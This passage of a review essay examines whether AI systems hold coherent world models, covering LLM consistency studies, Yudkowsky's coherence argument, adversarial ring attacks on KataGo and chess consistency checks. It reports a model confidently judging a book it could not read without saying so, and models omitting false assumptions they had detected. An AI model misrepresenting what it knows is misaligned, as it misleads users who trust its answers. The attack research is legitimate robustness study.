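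For every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. This is partly because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. A gap can therefore flag an unreliable answer even when nobody knows the truth, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the two answers conflicted badly, the sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

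A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average gap. In the verbal items, the true probability depended on hidden numbers behind words such as "usually". A model that always took "usually" to mean 80% when the hidden number was 70% would be wrong every time without contradicting itself. Its mistakes would match because it read the prompt the same way each time, not because it had a stored model of factories or pumps.

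Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most consistent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, though models from different companies differ in many other ways. Potash also compared the three wordings of each item within each model. For all seven models, wordings that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less consistent. All seven reasoned to some extent, so these results don't show that reasoning is useless. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), switching reasoning on made models in the Qwen 3 family more consistent across paraphrases.

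### One number behind sixteen answers

Potash asked only for probabilities. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also tested whether a model's decisions fit the probabilities it gave. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf, in which players hide their roles, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For each case, they used three prompts to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

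Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. One prompt's instruction was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. In another, missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Another was a bet that won 2 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking only when *p* is above one third.

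Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's answers about a case. For each yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

ln(P(yes)/P(no)) = α + β ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)),

with α and β fixed for each prompt. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the chance that a random case in which the model said yes had a higher prediction than a random case in which it said no, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They report AUCs above 0.90 for the most capable models. A broader version of the score, which also covers answers that aren't yes or no, ranged from 0.8 to 0.95 for these models. Weaker models scored much lower and tended to act only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet, an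 effect that had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

This is good evidence that capable models use the same information about a case to estimate and to decide. But that information could be very simple. If a model judged every kidney patient by age alone, one hidden number would predict all 16 answers. The study also didn't include any model stronger than GPT-5.6 Terra.

*z* also doesn't have to be a belief that the model already held. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, so these models were largely forming their estimates as they wrote.

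### Decisions and stated reasons

A model's decisions can agree with its probabilities even if the probabilities don't agree with one another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested both on medical diagnoses. They predicted whether each patient had the condition, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from the probability and the model's decision together. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had used, adding the decision shouldn't have improved the predictions. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model.

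The models did worse on the law of total probability. Their gaps were typically much larger than those of a standard statistical program trained on the same kind of data, and models that did well on decisions didn't necessarily do well on this test. The apparent conflict with Potash's results for the best models may be due to differences between the studies. Yamin and colleagues tested older models and asked how common various patient attributes were, which a model has to estimate partly from what it learned in training, while Potash's prompts contained records to calculate from.

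Models' stated reasons agree less well with their other answers than their stated probabilities do. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four small models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. A simple formula that gave each attribute a fixed weight predicted 80.4% of new choices. But the attribute a model named as most important had the most influence in the formula only 61.0% of the time.

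Some mismatches were close calls between two attributes. But when the formula and the model's stated reason pointed to different attributes, removing the formula's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief", meaning that the choices have a regular structure that the models can only partly report. They don't claim that this structure connects to any wider model of the world, and a few fixed weights are the kind of rule of thumb that a patchwork contains.

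### Answers under pressure

Some researchers ask a model the same question again in a different context. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence before each question. For example, an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. They compared 30 answers given with the extra sentences to 30 given without them.

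Across 16 models, stable answers were more often right. The stability score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.917 on arithmetic problems, 0.823 on short factual questions, and only 0.597 on high-school statistics. The models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to many of the statistics questions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to shared misconceptions. Stability is also easier to achieve than agreement between answers to different questions, since a memorised answer would be stable too.

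*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) examines how stable a model's belief is in light of its other beliefs. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. The paper uses probes to estimate how strongly a model supports a statement *P* given another statement *x*. It then takes every *x* that the model doesn't reject and defines the stability of *P* as the share of these for which that support stays above a threshold.

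Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 billion to 73 billion weights. The probabilities were exactly coherent for at most 0.21% of pairs of statements, but making a typical pair coherent required adjusting each probability by only about 1.5 percentage points for statements about city locations and 6.2 for word definitions. Some of that incoherence may come from the probes. When a simulated user challenged the models, the less stable of two equally supported beliefs moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the effect was statistically clear in only 11. Like Wu and colleagues, they warn that even a perfectly stable belief, one that survives all counterevidence, can be false.

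### Whether coherence rises with capability

More capable models mostly contradict themselves less on questions of fact and probability. Smolin and Wilder found this trend clearly across their nine models. *Same Question, Different Answers* found that consistency rose with size across Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, although even those that reasoned changed many answers.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to have found the opposite. They split a model's error into a systematic part, where it keeps making the same mistake, and a random part, where its answers vary. They call the random share of total error "error-incoherence". It grew as models reasoned for longer. Larger models showed less of it on easy questions, but the same or more on the hardest.

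A model's answers can become more consistent even as random error makes up a larger share of its total error. Suppose a small model has a systematic error of 0.30 and a random error of 0.10, while a large one has 0.04 and 0.06. The random share rises from 25% to 60%, but the large model's answers vary less. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency improved with model size.

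The evidence on preferences is less settled. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes an earlier finding that larger models have more coherent values, reporting that the largest version of a model was not the most coherent. Dies and colleagues likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and the stability of its beliefs, but the models they tested dated from 2024 and early 2025, and size is only a rough guide to capability.

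Graham and colleagues point out that varied answers needn't be contradictions at all, because a question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference. They wrote 175 questions designed to avoid both problems and asked each one 20 times. If a model's answers fall into incompatible positions with shares *pₖ*, the effective number of positions is

exp(−Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*),

which is 1 if the answers all agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06.

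The same study shows that a model can lose coherence and remain capable. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on several narrow data sets from earlier research, including one of harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model trained on those facts often claimed to be Hitler, but it was equally likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" It still solved 95% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94% for the original model. Coherence usually rises with capability, but a high score in one field doesn't guarantee it.

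### Contradictions the tests would miss

Most of these checks stay within one subject and put the relevant facts in the prompt. A model that reads carefully and calculates well can pass them by working out each answer from scratch. To test stored knowledge, researchers would have to ask about the real world in separate chats, as Filbry and colleagues did, but with the strongest current models.

Checks on pairs of answers also miss contradictions that appear only when three answers are compared. A model's answers might include that Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Anna. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Among 1,000 statements there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so researchers can test only a small sample and may miss rare contradictions.

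A change of fact would be a better test of integration, as with the hospital's allergy lists. Suppose a model is told that a major shipping canal has closed for a year. Its forecasts of freight prices, fuel demand and delivery times should all shift, and by amounts that are consistent with one another. The questions about careful newspapers and faulty pumps each add one fact whose relevance is obvious, whereas here the model would have to work out which of its other answers the news affects.

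## Whether people could spot incoherence in a system that outperforms them

Consistency checks have caught contradictions in today's language models, but a much more capable system might not contradict itself in ways people could foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes the best-known argument for this in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. If he is right, then as AI systems improve, people will find it harder to tell whether a system has an integrated world model or a patchwork of rules.

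### From taxi fares to an appearance of coherence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Contradictions cost a system something.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes costly behaviour if a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. If people can predict a contradiction, it is cheap to find.
4. Therefore, people can't predict specific contradictions in a sufficiently optimised system.

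To show what incoherent preferences can cost, Yudkowsky imagines someone in Berkeley who would rather be in San Francisco and pays $50 for a taxi there. They then decide they would rather be in San Jose, and once there, they would rather be in Berkeley. After paying $50 for each of these trips too, they have spent $150 and are back where they started. Contradictory beliefs can also lose money, because someone whose probabilities don't add up can be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable to them but together guarantee a loss.

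"Optimisation" here means any process that improves a system's performance, such as training, repairs by its developers, or changes the system makes to itself. It can remove irrational behaviour even if nobody recognises it as such. For example, if an AI spends its owner's money on circular taxi rides, its programmers will want to stop the waste even if they know no probability theory.

The third premise is that if a person can work out in advance that a system will contradict itself, a system with far more computing power than the person should be able to do the same calculation and avoid the mistake.

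Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect coherence, which would take too much computation. Suppose a system gives a mathematical conjecture a probability of 0.3. Someone then asks how likely it is that the conjecture and a certain smaller result are both true. The smaller result suggests a proof that the system hadn't considered before, so it answers 0.5. The two answers are incoherent, because the probability that both statements are true can't be higher than the probability that the conjecture is true. Any system with limited computing power may become incoherent in this way.

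His conclusion is therefore only that people won't be able to predict where a large contradiction will occur. Finding one contradictory pair of answers after asking a system thousands of questions wouldn't refute him, but correctly predicting the pair before asking would count against him.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives a name to systems like this. A system is *efficient* relative to you, in some field, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. For its beliefs, this means that you can't tell in which direction its estimates will be wrong. If *x* is its estimate of a quantity *X*, the condition is

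E[*X* | *x*, everything you know] = *x*.

Once you have heard the system's estimate, nothing you know gives you a reason to raise or lower it. For decisions, efficiency means the system's strategy serves its purposes at least as well as the best one you can think of.

An efficient system can still be wrong. Nobody expects an AI to know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if you could predict that its estimate would be 10% too high, the AI could have predicted that too and corrected it. Similarly, share prices sometimes turn out to be badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change in a large company's price over the next month.

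Efficiency depends on who is observing. An ordinary chess player who sees a modern program make a strange move should assume that the program has found something the player missed. A grandmaster with hours to study the position might still find a real mistake. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* says that people can't detect a chess program's systematic departures from winning play "without machine assistance". The qualification matters because anyone testing an AI can use a computer.

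Efficiency also describes only how a system looks from outside. A share price can be impossible to predict even though the traders who set it disagree and none of them has a complete model of the economy. The memoriser with 9,900 correct rules is efficient relative to the taxi's passenger. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes a similar point with two parked cars. One couple is happy to sit in their car, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, so an onlooker can't tell which couple is arguing.

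Arbital points out that an efficient AI must be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as accurately as any that people use. But a large enough patchwork might predict that accurately without a single shared store of information. So even if Yudkowsky's argument is sound, it doesn't show that highly capable systems will have integrated world models.

### Exceptions that Yudkowsky allows

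Some contradictions may be harmless. A weather service might give a 30% chance of rain on one page and 31% on another without any reader changing their plans. People could predict that such mismatches would occur, but if the mismatches did a system no harm, it would have no reason to use even a little computing power to remove them.

A training process could also produce a very capable system and still fail to remove one kind of contradiction. The contradiction would last only if the system didn't notice it, because otherwise the system would correct it.

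The third exception is brute force. Developers might make a system powerful by running known algorithms on a lot of hardware, and then prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński consider this difficult to arrange, because practical ways of building powerful AI tend to use strong, general optimisation, and a powerful agent would probably optimise itself further. But many existing systems partly fit the description. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during use, so only its developers can remove a contradiction from them.

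Yudkowsky also allows that some unknown way of reasoning may be better than probability theory and look incoherent by that theory's standards. He advises developers not to depend on an AI becoming coherent unless they have other safeguards.

These exceptions make the argument harder to test. If every system that people catch in a contradiction counts as insufficiently optimised, no contradiction could be evidence against the argument. To make it useful, one would have to say beforehand which systems are optimised enough.

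### Objections from Shah, Ngo and Grace

Much of the debate about this argument concerns whether AI will have goals, but the main objections also apply to beliefs. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behaviour can be coherent. In Grace's illustration, someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't tricked them, because they may have wanted to visit Paris. If we can always find a preference that explains what a system does, then the prediction that "it will appear coherent" is compatible with any behaviour.

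Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broadly agrees with Shah and extends the objection to beliefs. An observer sees only a limited number of a system's actions, and those actions would always be reasonable under some set of starting beliefs, however strange. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 60% chance of rain on Friday, then on Tuesday lowers it to 30%. The forecaster may have contradicted themselves, seen a new weather map or started with odd beliefs about Tuesdays.

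This is a good objection to judging beliefs by actions, but it is much weaker when a system states its probabilities. Gemini's two answers about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan added up to 123%, and no starting beliefs make that coherent. Researchers can also ask identical copies of a model related questions, which they can't do with a person. No time passes between the answers and neither copy has learned anything the other hasn't, so most of the usual explanations for a change of mind don't apply.

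Grace replies to Shah differently, arguing that a pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour less likely without making it impossible. The pressure also acts on what is inside a system. If a system's beliefs conflict, it may do worse because of them and so have a reason to change, even if an outsider could make up a coherent explanation for everything it has done.

However, Grace doubts that anyone knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which she mainly wrote, lists what has to be true before a system will correct itself. The system must be able to detect the contradiction, the likely loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, the loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to change itself. The contradiction could be difficult to detect if it lies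 in how a great many beliefs fit together. Grace also notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't made people coherent.

The best reply, which Grace partly anticipates, is that computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution far longer. Developers can also find and correct contradictions that a system can't find itself. The evidence from language models is mixed. The best ones in Potash's tests still contradicted themselves slightly, though a person couldn't have predicted the direction with a simple rule. Game-playing programs are a better test, because they have played far better than people for years.

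### A ring of stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays much better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search program then explores possible continuations and uses the same network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of *visits* is roughly how many positions the search examines before each move.

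In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. These attackers could see how KataGo's network would respond to a position, but couldn't see its weights. When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. With a simple rule against early passing, KataGo won all of the next 1,000 games against this attacker.

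The researchers then trained a second attacker against the protected version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo defends it too late. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected version playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected version with 4,096 visits per move, which is stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

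The attacker is bad enough at Go that amateurs can beat it, but people can use its method too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalls that people first found the weakness in about 2020 or 2021 and that other Go programs shared it.

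KataGo's predictions in these games were as bad as its moves. It typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, then reversed its estimate, often just one move before it lost the ring. A coherent forecaster's probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to give later. Let *q* be the chance that an estimate of 0.99 later falls to 0.05 or less. Even if the estimate rises to 1 in every other case,

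0.99 ≤ 0.05*q* + (1 − *q*),

so *q* can't be more than about 0.011. Such a collapse should happen in at most about one game in 90, but it was typical of games against this attacker. Anyone who knew the trick could predict that KataGo's estimate was far too high, so KataGo was not efficient relative to them.

KataGo's mistake contradicts the premise that strong optimisation removes serious, easily detected mistakes. It lost KataGo whole games, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that people can easily teach novices to defend against it. Yet it survived more than 15,000 days' worth of training on a powerful graphics processor. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither punishes the other's mistake. KataGo's 99% might even have been a fair forecast for a game against itself.

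Yudkowsky also assumes that a superintelligent system could use any reasoning that people could use to predict its errors. KataGo is better than people at Go overall, but it failed to learn something about rings of stones that amateurs learn easily. A system can therefore outperform people on average and still be worse than them in particular situations.

Yudkowsky could reply that KataGo falls under his exceptions, since its developers applied a known algorithm with a lot of computing power and it can't modify itself. That is a fair defence, but it means the exceptions cover a program that plays far better than the best human players.

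KataGo failed because it was wrong about which groups were safe, which depends on what could happen many moves later. It wasn't missing a transition model, since its search program applies the rules of Go exactly and always correctly computes the board position after a move.

### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. This share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The training worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

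Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and tried two others. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The other addressed a suggestion by KataGo's developer that its type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the non-profit institute FAR.AI.

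| Go program | Visits per move | Games won by a ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

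The attackers trained for different lengths of time, so the table can't be used to rank the repairs, but it does show that none of them removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't involve rings. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the attacker used this to win 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

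The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly change how hard a ring is for a person to defend, but each one was enough to defeat a program that had learned to handle the others. One would expect this if training had added rules for particular kinds of ring without teaching the program what they have in common. The result is better evidence of a patchwork than the original weakness, because the repaired programs had been trained on many examples.

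KataGo has since moved to transformers. The first official version to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and the first transformer networks joined its main training run on 25 August. These networks are stronger and more efficient than the older ones, but there is little reason to think the new architecture alone protects them, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness. The latest of KataGo's own networks in their results is from May 2024, so it is not known how well the newest ones resist the attack.

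### Chess positions that should have the same value

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports that a superhuman chess engine could give opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. Unlike a losing blunder in Go, this kind of mistake is a contradiction between two answers.

A mirror image is the simplest example of an equivalent position. If there are no pawns on the board and neither player can castle, reflecting the position from left to right changes nothing that matters, because every legal move has a mirrored counterpart. If an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning one position and a 40% chance of winning its mirror image, at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

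The weak premise here is that contradictions make an engine lose games. An engine may rarely reach the positions on which it contradicts itself, and it may win anyway when it does. Removing the contradictions would also slow the engine down. If it evaluated every position together with its mirror image, for example, it could examine only about half as many positions in the same time. If that lost more games than the contradictions did, training the engine to win would leave the contradictions in place.

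This is an example of Yudkowsky's harmless contradictions, but they are harmless only when the engine is used to win games. Someone using it to judge a particular position would still want to know that its answer depended on the board's orientation.

The chess result doesn't clearly contradict Yudkowsky's conclusion, because researchers have to run the engine on many positions to find a pair of incompatible evaluations, and they may have no idea beforehand which pairs will fail. But such a pair is equally good evidence that the engine isn't using one consistent model, whether people predicted it or a computer found it after a million attempts. Even if Yudkowsky is right about prediction, people with computers might still be able to find contradictions in a system that outperforms them.

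### Search, self-checking and retraining

With more search, KataGo lost less often to the original attacker but still lost most games. The attacker's win rate fell from 100% when KataGo didn't search to 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. Search can correct the network's error if it follows a line of play all the way to the capture. If it stops earlier, it relies on the same network's evaluation that the ring is safe, so an attacker can win by setting up a capture that search is unlikely to find until it is close.

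Self-checking works best on errors that vary from one version of a question to another. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives eight equivalent versions of a position, and KataGo by default averages its network's suggested moves over them. This can reduce the kind of contradiction that Fluri and colleagues found in chess. It doesn't help with rings, because the network misjudges a ring in every orientation, so the average contains the same mistake. An outside tool could catch this kind of error if it could work out the right answer independently, but no tool can calculate perfect play in a game as complicated as Go.

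Retraining was good at removing weaknesses that people had already found. In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games when it had enough search. Finding each new attack also took far more computing power than defending against it, 18 times as much over all nine rounds. Wang and colleagues think that with much more of this training, exploiting KataGo might eventually take too much computing power to be practical.

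So far, though, attackers have had the advantage. The last of the nine attackers took only 26% as much computing power to train as the defender it faced. Another attacker, trained without access to the earlier defenders, took less than 5% and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, although it won only 4% at 4,096. After each repair, people couldn't have drawn the exact ring that would defeat the next network, but they could reasonably have predicted that some ring would, and efficiency rules out that kind of systematic prediction.

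A system that kept learning while people used it would be harder to exploit. In these experiments KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so it could lose to the same trick repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender as attackers look for weaknesses, or training it against a varied population of opponents that might discover rings on their own. Either approach would bring the training closer to the general optimisation that Yudkowsky's argument assumes, but a person or program would still have to find a mistake before training could correct it.

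## What people infer from an AI's answers

When a taxi's navigator names a tiny alley behind the fish market, the passenger assumes that the navigator also knows the way to the main station. This is usually a safe assumption about people, because they tend to learn the big streets before the alleys, and addition before calculus. Someone who can answer a hard question can probably answer the easier ones. But the memoriser has separate rules for the alley and the station, and could have either without the other.

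### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured how people make this inference about AI. They asked each person how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Then they showed the person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 kinds of test.

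For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether the AI would get the other right. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. A program trained on the judgments predicted a 46% chance of a changed estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. If a model got a basic question about colour wrong, people were likely to change their minds about whether it could answer a complex chemistry question, but a right answer made little difference. They would probably judge a person the same way.

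Language models don't always meet these expectations. People who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident that the model would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but the largest Llama-2 model solved only one of the two.

A more capable model can give people more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who knows the weaker model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. If the same user sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, trusts it with all three subjects, and asks equally many questions in each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

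To see whether this happens with real models, they scored people's expectations against the actual answers of eight models. For each question, the score is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *b* is the person's confidence, *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the importance of doubting a wrong answer. Someone who relies on a model only when at least 99% confident has an α of 99. After rescaling so that 1 was perfect, GPT-4 scored best when α was 1, with 0.57. When α was 99 it scored worst, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a small early model, scored 0.392.

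That reversal is very small. The confidence figures also came from the program trained on the survey, not from people who had used each model. All eight models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

But different things are difficult for people and for current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared them on questions meant to be easy for people. People scored lowest on mathematics (76%) and reasoning (77%) and highest on questions about pictures (84%). The models averaged 98% on mathematics and 83% on pictures. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the subjects is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was −0.64. Someone who judges a question's difficulty by their own experience will therefore often misjudge how difficult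 it is for a model.

### Confidence from the way an answer reads

When people can't check an answer, they have to judge it partly by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well this works. The probability a language model gives each possible answer is a reasonable guide to whether that answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In the main experiments, 301 people read explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

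People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with words that matched the underlying probability, such as an expression of doubt when the probability was low. This made people's estimates more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of their overconfidence had therefore come from the original wording, which left out useful information the system had about its own reliability.

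The choice of questions may exaggerate the problem. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected a model's usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident even if they had read the explanations sensibly. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of the explanations' length.

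Newer models can also sound as if they know something they don't. In a small test in 2026, a tester bought a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster. The publisher had printed only 2,000 copies, and there was apparently no digital version. The tester asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol what it made of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricket. The model cited facts about Fry's cricket from the internet and replied that the description was a little too kind, which it attributed to Winterbottom's admiration for Fry.

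According to the tester, almost nothing in the reply matched the book. The model didn't disclose that it couldn't read the text at any level of reasoning effort the tester chose. When the tester added a request for humility and no unsupported claims, only the low-effort version did so. The others mostly sounded more tentative.

A user would naturally assume that anyone who calls a passage too kind has read it. One question about one book can't show how often this happens. People sometimes do something similar, as when Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never took place and three named a real treaty.

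The model may not have detected that it lacked the book, or it may have detected this and not said so. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models challenge false assumptions in requests for recommendations, shows that models can leave out a problem they have detected. It examined the written reasoning and answers of seven models. When the reasoning identified a false assumption, the answer did not point it out 27% of the time. A confident mistake is therefore weak evidence of what information a system contains.

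### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Teachers make a similar inference when they use a few exam answers to judge whether a student understands a whole subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this usually works. If someone thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, all their haikus will be wrong in the same way. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every common misunderstanding. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a *keystone*.

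More formally, an interpretation *f* of a concept gives a verdict on every possible example or definition. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F* the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions *S* can serve as a keystone if, for every *f* in *F*,

*f* = *f*\* on *S* implies *f* = *f*\* everywhere.

This guarantee covers only the interpretations in *F*. If a language model misunderstands a concept in a way that no person does, it can pass the exam and still misapply the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

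The researchers tested seven models, none newer than early 2025, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. Error rates for writing examples ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL.

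The models also had to judge whether given examples fitted the concept. They were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, which is the error rate doubled so that guessing would score 1.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't show understanding even in people. It adds that nobody gave people the same tasks. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) notes that this omission is common in tests of human-like ability. Mancoridis and colleagues concluded from looking through the failures that a person who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't measure this.

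The post is wrong on one point. It halves all three error rates to undo the doubling, but the paper had doubled only the rate for judging examples. This makes the models' error rates for writing and editing seem half as high as they were.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the objection about memorised definitions. When they also required a model to judge several examples correctly before crediting it with understanding, its performance on further examples improved only modestly. However, some of the examples were hard to classify. The examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which biases each post showed.

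Another of their experiments avoids most of these objections. A model wrote an example that was meant either to fit a concept or not to fit it, then judged in a separate query whether it fit. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. It seems to have used partly different information for writing examples and for judging them, as one would expect from a patchwork. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time.

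Reasoning didn't help on every test, though. When models wrote questions and answers and then graded the answers, o3-mini graded incorrectly about a third of the time. The model had deliberately made some of the answers slightly wrong, so the test may partly measure how well a model can write a convincing mistake.

### Mitchell's case from uneven ability

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. A system may solve advanced mathematics problems and fail elementary ones, or summarise a non-existent book as confidently as a real one. Mitchell thinks such failures reveal something about what is inside the systems.

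In one of her examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of that day's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Researchers at Apple found that several models did much worse when problems included irrelevant details of this kind.

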